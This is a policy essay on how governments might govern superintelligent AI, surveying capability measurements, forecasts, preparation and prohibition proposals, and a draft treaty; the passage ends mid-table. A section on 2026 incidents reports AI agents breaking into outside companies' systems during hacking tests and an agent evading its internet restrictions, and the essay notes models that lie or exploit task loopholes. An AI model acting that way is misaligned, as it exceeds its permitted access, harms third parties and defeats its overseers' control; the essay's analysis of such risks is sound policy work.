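# How governments could govern superintelligent AI, and whether policy experts can influence the result

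## What superintelligence is and what governments can do about it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive work, from mathematics and engineering to persuasion and strategy. No one has shown that such a system exists, but the companies with the most capable AI are trying to automate their own research, and some well-placed researchers think superintelligence could follow within a year or two. Governments therefore have to decide what to forbid, license, own or tax before they can examine the technology. It is also unclear whether policy experts can influence those decisions.

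### The terms

Transformative AI means AI that can do essentially all economically valuable work, whether or not it is superintelligent. A system that matched a competent worker in every occupation, at lower cost, would upend the labour market even if it did not outperform the best people in any field. A government worried about wages and tax revenue may have to act earlier than one worried about losing control of AI.

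Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The newest public models in late November 2026 included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini Neon, according to *AI #196* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Developers also keep stronger models in-house. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. A law that takes effect only when a company releases a model would not cover these models.

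Recursive self-improvement (RSI) here means AI systems designing and training more capable successors with little or no human work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines it more broadly, as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI, which is already happening. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) uses the term only for the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor autonomously, which nobody has reported. The paper also describes a growing number of members of the US Congress calling for bans on RSI. Such a ban would outlaw current practice at the frontier developers if it used OpenAI's definition, but would not yet outlaw anything if it used the narrower one.

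Some critics doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Alexander quotes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, objects that intelligence is not a quantity one can extrapolate from animals to humans to machines. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that later models are more intelligent than earlier ones in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument requires only this. His reply seems enough to rescue the concept, since the definition does not require omniscience. But Pinker's point about unevenness still holds. A system could be dangerous in one field, such as hacking, but mediocre in others, and so fall well short of superintelligence.

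### Where AI stands in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, calculated by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Featured Research* gives the time horizon's doubling time as seven months in the original work. By November 2026, press accounts put it at four months, as in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

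METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That was about the longest horizon METR's tasks could measure. The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. thezvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* quotes figures of under four hours at an 80% success rate and under five minutes at 99%.

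METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) fairly summarizes the situation: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (R&D is research and development). Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports continued exponential gains on some capabilities and weaker results on work that requires judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

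Automated AI research could speed up everything else. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools) went from completing 23% to 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Results varied by type of task, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. As iXBT notes in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI staff may also have changed which tasks they handed over as the models improved, and they still credit people with most of the main ideas behind the company's recent models.

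The most discussed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine internal data and interview staff over 11 weeks. METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the Indian Express. It more broadly estimates a speed-up of about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

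Outsiders cannot check that last figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He also pointed to METR's finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

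The measurement has practical consequences because Anthropic had made an if-then commitment, which names in advance a measurable capability and the safeguards it triggers. Anthropic promised tighter security and closer monitoring of its own AI development if AI sped up research enough to yield two years of progress in one. In August it said that its models had not reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. So the company and a reviewer with unusual access could disagree about whether the condition had been met.

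Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a clear pass or fail, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing far shorter tasks in real research. He finds that the length of task AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is compatible with METR's result, which concerns well-specified tasks. How much of AI research consists of such tasks remains in dispute.

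### How far forecasts differ

Paul Christiano thinks much of it does. He helped to invent a technique behind modern chatbots, later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks for himself. By superintelligence he means systems so much better than people at almost everything that people would have little chance of controlling them. In November 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one third if AI development continues on its current trajectory without slowing down (thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

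He reasons partly by analogy. AI produced a surge of mathematical results in October 2026, and he told a Toronto audience that machine learning is similar enough to mathematics to see the same surge (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He conceded that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power. METR's finding about judgment is some evidence against the analogy, since a computer can't check whether a choice of research direction is right.

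OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system would not necessarily be superintelligent, and the target has no stated probability of being met.

Scott Alexander gives a much longer timeline in *My AI Opinions*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that others use differently, as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He expects a further delay before AI actually does even half of that work, with a 50% chance that the delay is under ten years.

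That leaves one chance in four that AGI comes after 2045 or not at all. Alexander keeps it partly in case he is wrong about everything, and partly to leave room for researchers who regard AI as a normal technology. He also lists more specific possible causes of delay, including a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 and a lack of training data at the top of the human range. Mowshowitz expects less delay. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a system that fully automates AI research in 2027 at not far below one half. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised to see nothing close to such a system by the end of 2028.

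Different definitions explain some of this spread, but surely not most of it. Christiano uses a stricter definition than Alexander, yet he gives a one-in-three chance that AI will meet it within a year, while Alexander gives a one-in-four chance that AI will meet his looser definition by 2027.

Economists and decision theorists distinguish risk, where the odds are known, from deep uncertainty, where decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, how causes lead to outcomes, or how to value those outcomes. A couple buying a house faces both. Fire is a risk that an insurer can price from long records of house fires. Whether the town will be a good place to live in forty years is deeply uncertain, because no record gives the odds, nobody can say which industries or policies will decide it, and the couple may not agree on what makes a place good. Superintelligence resembles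 the second problem in all three respects, and methods exist for choosing policies under deep uncertainty without first settling on a forecast.

### When agents left their tests

Some of the evidence from 2026 comes from events rather than forecasts. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them.

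On 26 August, METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) say the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to seize full control. Those are large differences, but the case still shows that a test of hacking ability can end in a real attack on another company.

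On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press also reported that OpenAI agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

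The companies responded first. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and announced a wider pause in September that covered its most capable models, but by late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump as opponents.

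### What a government can do

The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* lists proposals from pauses and licensing to new international institutions. Most use one or more of seven ordinary instruments of government, which would apply to a frontier developer roughly as follows.

- Forbid: a law could make it an offence to build superintelligence, or to let AI systems train their successors without human direction.
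- License: the developer would need a permit before it trained or released a model above some level of capability, and the regulator could attach conditions or withdraw the permit.
- Inspect: officials or approved outsiders could test unreleased models and read internal records, much as METR did at Anthropic, but without needing the company's invitation.
- Tax: the state could levy a charge on the developer's profits, its computing power or its shares.
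- Own: the state could buy a stake in the developer, take it over, or build a rival laboratory of its own.
- Fund: public money could pay for safety research and government testing, or for computing power that the developer receives only on conditions.
- Negotiate: a government could seek voluntary commitments from the developer, or an agreement with other states that binds their developers too.

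Any of these requires state capacity, meaning the staff, information, legal powers and equipment to carry out a policy. Real proposals also combine them. In November 2026, a report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for independent monitors inside AI companies, a power to cap RSI, and emergency shutdown orders if catastrophe is imminent. Hashim and colleagues report that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January, when a newly elected Congress also convenes.

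People who agree on this list of instruments still disagree about which to use and when. Those who would prepare now and decide later want governments to build expertise and emergency powers but leave the largest choices open until the evidence improves. Prohibitionists want to outlaw the development of superintelligence before anyone achieves it. Supporters of pacing and licensing would let frontier development continue at a limited speed, with permits that depend on passing safety tests. Others want the state to own the frontier developers or direct their work, because they think private companies should not hold such power. The remaining camp would rely on existing law and the companies' own controls, because it expects new rules written in advance to do more harm than good.

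## The case for preparing now and deciding later

People who would prepare now and decide later argue that a frontier developer can train a more capable model in months, while a government may need years to build the capacity to test it. If the government waits until the danger is plain, it will have to choose between doing nothing and acting in ignorance. They conclude that it should start building that capacity now, even though nobody yet knows which rules it will want.

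Over ten years this argument has gone from an abstract philosophical paper to a list of 23 measures for named US agencies.

### What almost everyone would have reason to want

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) assume without argument that superintelligence is coming this century and ask what governments should aim for. They wrote a first version in 2016 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a book chapter followed in 2020.

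The obvious difficulty is that people want different things from government. Bostrom and colleagues look for changes of emphasis that superintelligence would give almost everyone a reason to make, whatever they valued beforehand. They don't defend one theory of justice or work out what each of several theories implies. Suppose someone thinks the state should give economic equality a weight of X today. The special circumstances of superintelligence, which the paper labels Y, might give that person a reason to change the weight to f(X), where f is a function that takes the old weight and returns the new one.

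In the simplest case, f adds a constant. As an invented example, a libertarian might give equality a weight of 1 out of 10 and a socialist might give it 7. If f adds 2, they end up at 3 and 9, so both have moved in the same direction and are still six points apart. Arrows drawn from every starting point to its end point would form what mathematicians call a vector field, which gives the method its name. f can also be more complicated. In a very rich world, some kinds of inequality might stop mattering while others mattered more, and people would then have to rethink what they meant by equality.

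The method works only if such patterns exist. If superintelligence had a different implication for every ideology, f would just be a lookup table, and the analyst would again have to consider ideologies one at a time. Bostrom and colleagues also discard patterns that nobody could want everyone to follow. For example, superintelligence might give each of two rivals a stronger reason to attack the other, but neither would welcome a general policy of more attacks.

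They sort the resulting aims, which they call desiderata, into four groups.

**Efficiency** means enlarging and protecting the total available to everyone. Superintelligence might help someone discover a weapon that is cheap to build and could destroy humanity. Preventing anyone from building it could take surveillance and international agreement on a scale that few people would accept today. Anyone who wants humanity to survive, whatever their motive, therefore has more reason than usual to want some actor to be able to impose such measures if nothing milder would work. Bostrom and colleagues call this conditional stabilisation. They recommend having the ability to impose these measures, but using it only if the alternative is catastrophe.

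**Allocation** is about who gets what. By the paper's arithmetic, 5% of world output could pay every person $40,000 a year if the economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. A guaranteed income would then cost a smaller share of output than it would now and pay far more, so anyone who sees some merit in the idea today should see more in it then. Similarly, it might hardly matter whether an extremely rich state gave 1% or 10% of its output in foreign aid, but the difference between 0.1% and nothing could decide whether the rest of the world lived well. The resulting aim is mainly to keep generosity from falling to zero. The paper calls it epsilon-magnanimity, after the mathematician's symbol for a tiny positive quantity.

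**Population** is about the creation of new beings, including digital minds that might deserve moral consideration. Such minds could copy themselves quickly, and copies would tend to vote alike. If they had the vote, a faction could win elections by multiplying its supporters. A democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let power pass to whoever could pay for the most copies. So even someone who thinks the state should stay out of decisions about having children would have reason to want rules on making digital persons in place before the copying began.

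**Process** is about how governments decide. States usually take years to negotiate and ratify a treaty. If the transition to superintelligence took months, a treaty begun in response would come too late, so governments would need a way to make and carry out decisions much faster. Bostrom and colleagues allow that governments could instead have the ability to slow development until ordinary institutions can keep up.

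Those two abilities lead to very different policies, and the method gives no basis for choosing between them. It also leaves conflicts between the desiderata unresolved. Bostrom and colleagues want fast progress, partly so that people now alive can benefit, but also caution and thorough safety work. They want power to be widely spread, but also want the option of intensive global surveillance. Two people could accept every shift in priorities that the method recommends and still disagree about these trade-offs, because the shifts would not make their priorities the same. Bostrom and colleagues say their list is incomplete and leave concrete proposals to later work, which would have to suit each actor's resources and politics.

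The method also does not give a reason to act today. Its f gives the weight a goal should have once circumstances Y arise, but does not determine what a minister in 2026 should do if she thinks Y has a one-in-five chance of ever arising. She could accept the whole analysis and still wait. To persuade her to start now, someone has to show that by waiting she would lose something she could not get back.

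### Which problems can wait for better advisers

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues against working only on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and leaving other problems for later. The case for delay is that if developers solve alignment, governments could ask an aligned superintelligence how to handle everything else, and if they fail, nothing else will matter.

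MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could well drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and that governments would face many hard decisions before they had such an adviser. To illustrate the speed, they compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. On that timeline, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, the Second World War lasts about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

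A tenfold speedup in technological change would do more than fit the same history into less time, because people would not think ten times faster and many institutions keep to a fixed calendar. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has to give at least 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings, which may be why it didn't meet about the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine until almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through a century of normal technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

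MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast on an estimate of research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. On their figures from early 2025, efficiency improvements multiply the number of equally good models that the same computing power can run by about ten each year, and the computing power available for running models grew about 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continue, the number of AI researchers of a given quality grows 25-fold every year. This adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small part of the research, but once AI contributes as much as people do, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate. They expect computing power to reach physical limits within about a decade, but they calculate that AI research effort could grow a hundred-billion-fold before then, even if AI does nothing to speed up its own improvement.

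The step from effort to progress seems the weakest. A million extra researchers do not make a drug trial finish much sooner, and the authors accept that fields with slow or expensive experiments would speed up less. They also concede that people could reasonably doubt whether research effort rises in line with the number of AI researchers. However, even half of their forecast would mean fifty years of change in ten, enough to overwhelm institutions that take years to act.

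Governments could leave a problem to AI advisers if the advisers will arrive before the problem does, and if the good solutions will still be available by then. Engineering a settlement around another star can presumably wait, since nobody can go there yet. A rule about who may claim the star is different, because whoever arrives first might be impossible to remove.

Some problems will arrive before there is a superintelligent AI to help solve them. A less capable system could help someone design a dangerous virus. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not superintelligent, and OpenAI had no superintelligent system to advise it.

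Other problems may arise late but have to be addressed early. One reason is that early decisions set precedents. Decisions about protocols and liability from the internet's early years still shape it, and rules for AI agents could last as long. Another reason is that institutions take time to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that agreements to share power have to come before an intelligence explosion, and Bostrom and colleagues had already explained why such agreements might be easier to reach beforehand. While nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, each country has a reason to promise to share the gains as insurance against losing, but a country that has already won no longer has that reason.

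A minister who would rather wait can still leave some questions for later, but she needs to identify now the ones whose solutions will not be available later. One proposal is to remove the rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI. This would let her defer more decisions, because good advice would reach government sooner.

### Radical optionality

MacAskill and Moorhouse's agenda ranges from the location of chip factories to property rights in space. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) focuses on laws a legislature could pass soon. Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, where Bullock also works. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while quickly building the ability to regulate it well, in case that proves necessary.

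The case for preparing now and deciding later has four assumptions. The first is that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, is a real possibility within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what it will be able to do, what its risks and benefits will be, or how best to manage them. The third is that a technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight. The fourth is that the institutions to oversee it will take years to build.

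Winter and Bullock's online preview of their essay lists a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The essay omits it. The case for preparing does not need this assumption, since pessimists also want competent regulators, but the case for deciding later seems to need something like it. Winter and Bullock justify not restricting development in the meantime by a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. Someone who thinks superintelligence is an exception could accept the essay's four assumptions and still want strict rules today.

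Most of the powers they propose would give the government better information. Companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive matters confidentially to a federal agency. Reporting need not be a heavy burden. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and since abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Auditors would later check whether companies had adequate safety plans and followed them. Employees could warn the government of a serious danger without fear of being fired, even if their employer had broken no law. Government testers would examine frontier models, and officials would help companies protect their models from foreign spies.

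The essay also recommends rules that regulators can change quickly. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending under $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. If the bill had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another law to correct the threshold, whereas an agency could have revised its own definition much faster. For similar reasons, Winter and Bullock oppose federal laws that would cancel state AI rules before Congress has rules to replace them.

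They consider hiring the most important task, and would create a reserve of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. The strategy is radical mainly because they would have governments spend almost any amount of money and political effort on it, and worry only about harm to innovation.

### Twenty-three measures for the United States

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined the request in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They found decent evidence that companies are getting closer to automating AI research. They found mostly qualitative arguments that this would be dangerous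 and that pacing is the right response, but they could not rule those arguments out.

They therefore looked for measures that would be worth having either way, and set five tests. A measure should:

- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear;
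- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage; and
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

They recommend 23 measures in seven areas.

| Area | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Congress requires companies to report incidents and protects whistleblowers |
| State capacity | 3 | Congress gives the government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year |
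| Risk management | 1 | The centre writes guidelines for a period of very rapid AI progress |
| Verification | 6 | Government and industry build a data centre whose activity others can check |
| Resilience | 2 | Agencies invest in defences against cyberattacks and biological threats |
| US lead | 7 | Congress closes gaps in the export controls on AI chips |
| Diplomacy | 2 | The US and China develop risk guidelines together |

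The testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. The Institute for Progress thinks it needs, at a minimum, 184 staff, some of them working inside the AI companies, and a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. The verification measures are included because rival states would be unlikely to keep an agreement to limit AI research unless they could check on each other. No such agreement exists, but the equipment for checking would take time to develop.

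Some of the 23 measures pass the five tests more easily than others. A government that funds CAISI will probably be glad it did, whatever happens. The seven measures to extend the US lead are more contentious, as they include tighter chip controls and help building data centres and power supplies. The Institute for Progress argues that a larger lead would give the US more time and more leverage. Someone who thinks the race itself is the main danger could well regret measures that speed up one side, and tighter controls on China might make the joint guidelines harder to negotiate.

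Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes favourably of the list in *Import AI 468*, saying it would give countries "more moves they can make on the gameboard" as powerful AI develops (Clark, 2026). His approval could mean that the measures are sensible, that they would require little of companies like his, or both.

### What preparation has to be worth

Preparing now is worth the cost if strict rules are likely enough to prove necessary, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that building the capacity to regulate AI costs $3 billion and that, if strict rules prove necessary, having this capacity ready averts a $50 billion loss that a late start could not. If the probability that they prove necessary is *p*, preparation is worth *p* × $50 billion on average. This exceeds the $3 billion cost when *p* is above 3/50, or 6%.

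So people with very different forecasts can support the same spending. A sceptic who puts the probability at 10% and a pessimist who puts it at 70% should both support it, since they need to agree only that the probability is above 6%. But this threshold depends heavily on how well the capacity works. If it averted only half the loss, the probability would have to be above 12%.

Winter and Bullock go much further, claiming that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of "some positive impact" on the transition to transformative AI would justify its cost a thousand times over. In the illustration, a 5% chance is worth $2.5 billion, less than the $3 billion the capacity costs. It would repay that cost a thousand times over only if the loss averted were $60 trillion, about three quarters of the world's output in 2017. A true catastrophe could cost that much, but not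 every measure with some chance of helping would avert one, so governments still have to ask which measures are likely to work.

Actual spending proposals are far more modest. Ten years of CAISI at $84 million a year would cost $840 million. Against the same invented loss, this would pay for itself at a probability of just under 2%, if an agency of 184 people could avert such a loss at all.

### Waste, misuse and delay

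Early work may be wasted if AI progress stalls. Winter and Bullock accept that most of their measures would then be redundant, and their reply is essentially the calculation above. The Institute for Progress has a better reply, which is to try to pick measures that are useful anyway. Stronger defences against cyberattacks and epidemics, for example, would be worth having even if AI never improved again.

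Governments can also prepare for the wrong thing. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. This risk is a strong objection to writing detailed rules early. It is a weaker objection to hiring people who can write good rules when they are needed, but it still has some force because skills go out of date. An expert in testing the chatbots of 2026 may know little about the systems of 2032, so governments would have to keep paying to renew the capacity they built.

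Misuse is a more serious worry. Regulators may look for reasons to use new powers, and a government may use those powers against its opponents. In the illustration, a 10% chance of abuse that did $20 billion of damage would add $2 billion to the expected cost and raise the break-even probability from 6% to 10%.

Winter and Bullock take this seriously. They write that the US Department of War appears to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. A government might urgently need those powers in a real emergency, for example to shut a company out of the defence supply chain or make it change a dangerous model. But because the powers can be misused in this way, Winter and Bullock leave any large expansion of emergency powers out of their proposals. They would also strengthen oversight by elected officials,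 and they suggest that governments should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They doubt that a government could do much harm by being very good at safety testing.

Winter and Bullock seem right about testing, but a government that followed their advice might learn within days that a model was dangerous and have no legal means to stop it. It would have to ask the legislature, and they point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If events move as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, deciding later requires a legislature that can decide quickly, and better-informed agencies do not ensure that it can. The report to California's governor would create emergency shutdown powers in advance, which a government could abuse. Nobody in this camp seems to have found a power that is strong enough for an emergency but not open to abuse.

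The remaining objection is that preparation may become a reason never to act. There will always be more to learn, and a company that dislikes regulation can sincerely support another round of study. Winter and Bullock want governments to regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed", but they do not say who must find it clear or what would make it clear. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to draft guidelines that include if-then commitments, but it expressly does not recommend that the government or the companies commit to any particular set. In their shorter *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

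One reply is that preparation makes action more likely, because a government that receives regular reports will notice danger sooner and have people who know what to do about it. Winter and Bullock also make a political argument to those who want stricter rules. They said in April 2026 that a moratorium on building data centres, or a treaty against frontier development, had no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the US or Europe. Supporters of such measures could therefore back preparation now and keep campaigning for the stricter rules. This assumes that a modest law does not use up the political will for a stronger one. Their view of what could pass also looks less secure than it did in April, now that more members of Congress want to ban recursive self-improvement and California is considering a power to cap it.

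A preparatory law could reduce the danger of endless delay by naming a trigger, a person who must certify whether it has been met, and a safeguard that takes effect unless the legislature votes otherwise. People could still disagree about whether the trigger had been met, as METR and Anthropic did about whether Anthropic's models had reached the company's own threshold. But those who wanted to do nothing would have to win a vote to block the safeguard.

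Until someone pulls such a trigger, frontier developers will keep training more capable models, so deciding to wait means letting them continue. Winter and Bullock think this is reasonable. They argue that research would continue in authoritarian states if democracies restricted it, and that powerful AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. But a well-staffed testing agency would do little to reassure someone who expects the first superintelligence to escape human control if the law lets a company build it in the meantime.

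## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Prohibitionists do not think a well-informed regulator is enough, because once it had clear evidence that a superintelligence was out of control, it could no longer do anything about it. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under human control.
2. If people lost control of one, they could not regain it, and everyone might die.
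3. Competition means that no company or state can remove the danger by stopping alone.
4. States should therefore forbid superintelligence jointly, at least until someone learns how to control it.

The most detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) supports the first premise by pointing out that developers do not write an AI system's behaviour line by line. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can read a goal from those numbers or write one into them. Users can still trick frontier models into producing forbidden material, and the models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. Companies hope that AI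 will do much of the research needed to fix these problems. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to do so, while stronger ones may already be too dangerous to trust.

Someone may still find a method in time, and Scher and colleagues don't claim to have fully defended the premise. But they think a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most gave a lower chance.

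The second premise separates superintelligence from most dangerous technologies, which societies learn to regulate partly from accidents. A superintelligence with its own goals might have reason to stop people from building a rival. On the third premise, Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the delay might be a couple of years.

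The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption, that a joint ban could work and would do less harm than it prevented. Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects this. On 30 November 2026 he called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He believes AI can be built safely, yet last year he put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*. A risk that high would justify stopping by MIRI's standard.

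### Who supports a ban

In October 2025 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched the best-known call for a ban, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want a prohibition until scientists widely agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed, including 5,000 through a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, President Trump's former adviser, among the first to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates and calls the signatories the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety. The Statement probably attracted such a broad group partly because it doesn't specify who would enforce the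 ban, or how.

*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reports that the institute's own polling at the time found 64% agreement with the Statement and 5% support for the status quo. This is weak evidence of support for an actual ban, because the institute campaigns for prohibition and people can agree with the Statement without having considered consequences such as slower medical progress or foreign inspectors in American data centres. In November 2026, most voters who faced ballot measures on AI data centres voted against the centres, but that was not an endorsement of a ban on superintelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes the backlash largely to electricity bills, noise and other local effects.

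The campaign group ControlAI lobbies legislators country by country. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that the United States should ban superintelligence at home and then lead efforts to reach a treaty. He says more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned of extinction and called for binding limits, though some may want limits well short of a ban.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Individuals could face 20 years in prison, and the government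 could dissolve offending companies. Some employees of frontier developers, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

Democrats have since won both houses, and Sanders plans to revive the bill in January. Trump could still veto it. Even if the bill became law, the US would at first be halting alone, and MIRI thinks a lone halt would delay superintelligence by only months. To address this, the bill would make it US policy to seek agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

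### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty they would like states to sign. In Article I, each state promises not to develop superintelligence or let anyone in its territory do so. It also promises to stop work that materially advances towards superintelligence, because nobody knows which advance would produce it.

Article II defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human cognitive ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector could hardly test for that, so the article adds a presumption that anyone who breaks the treaty's computing limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

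Article IV sets those limits by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, over 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ | Forbidden |
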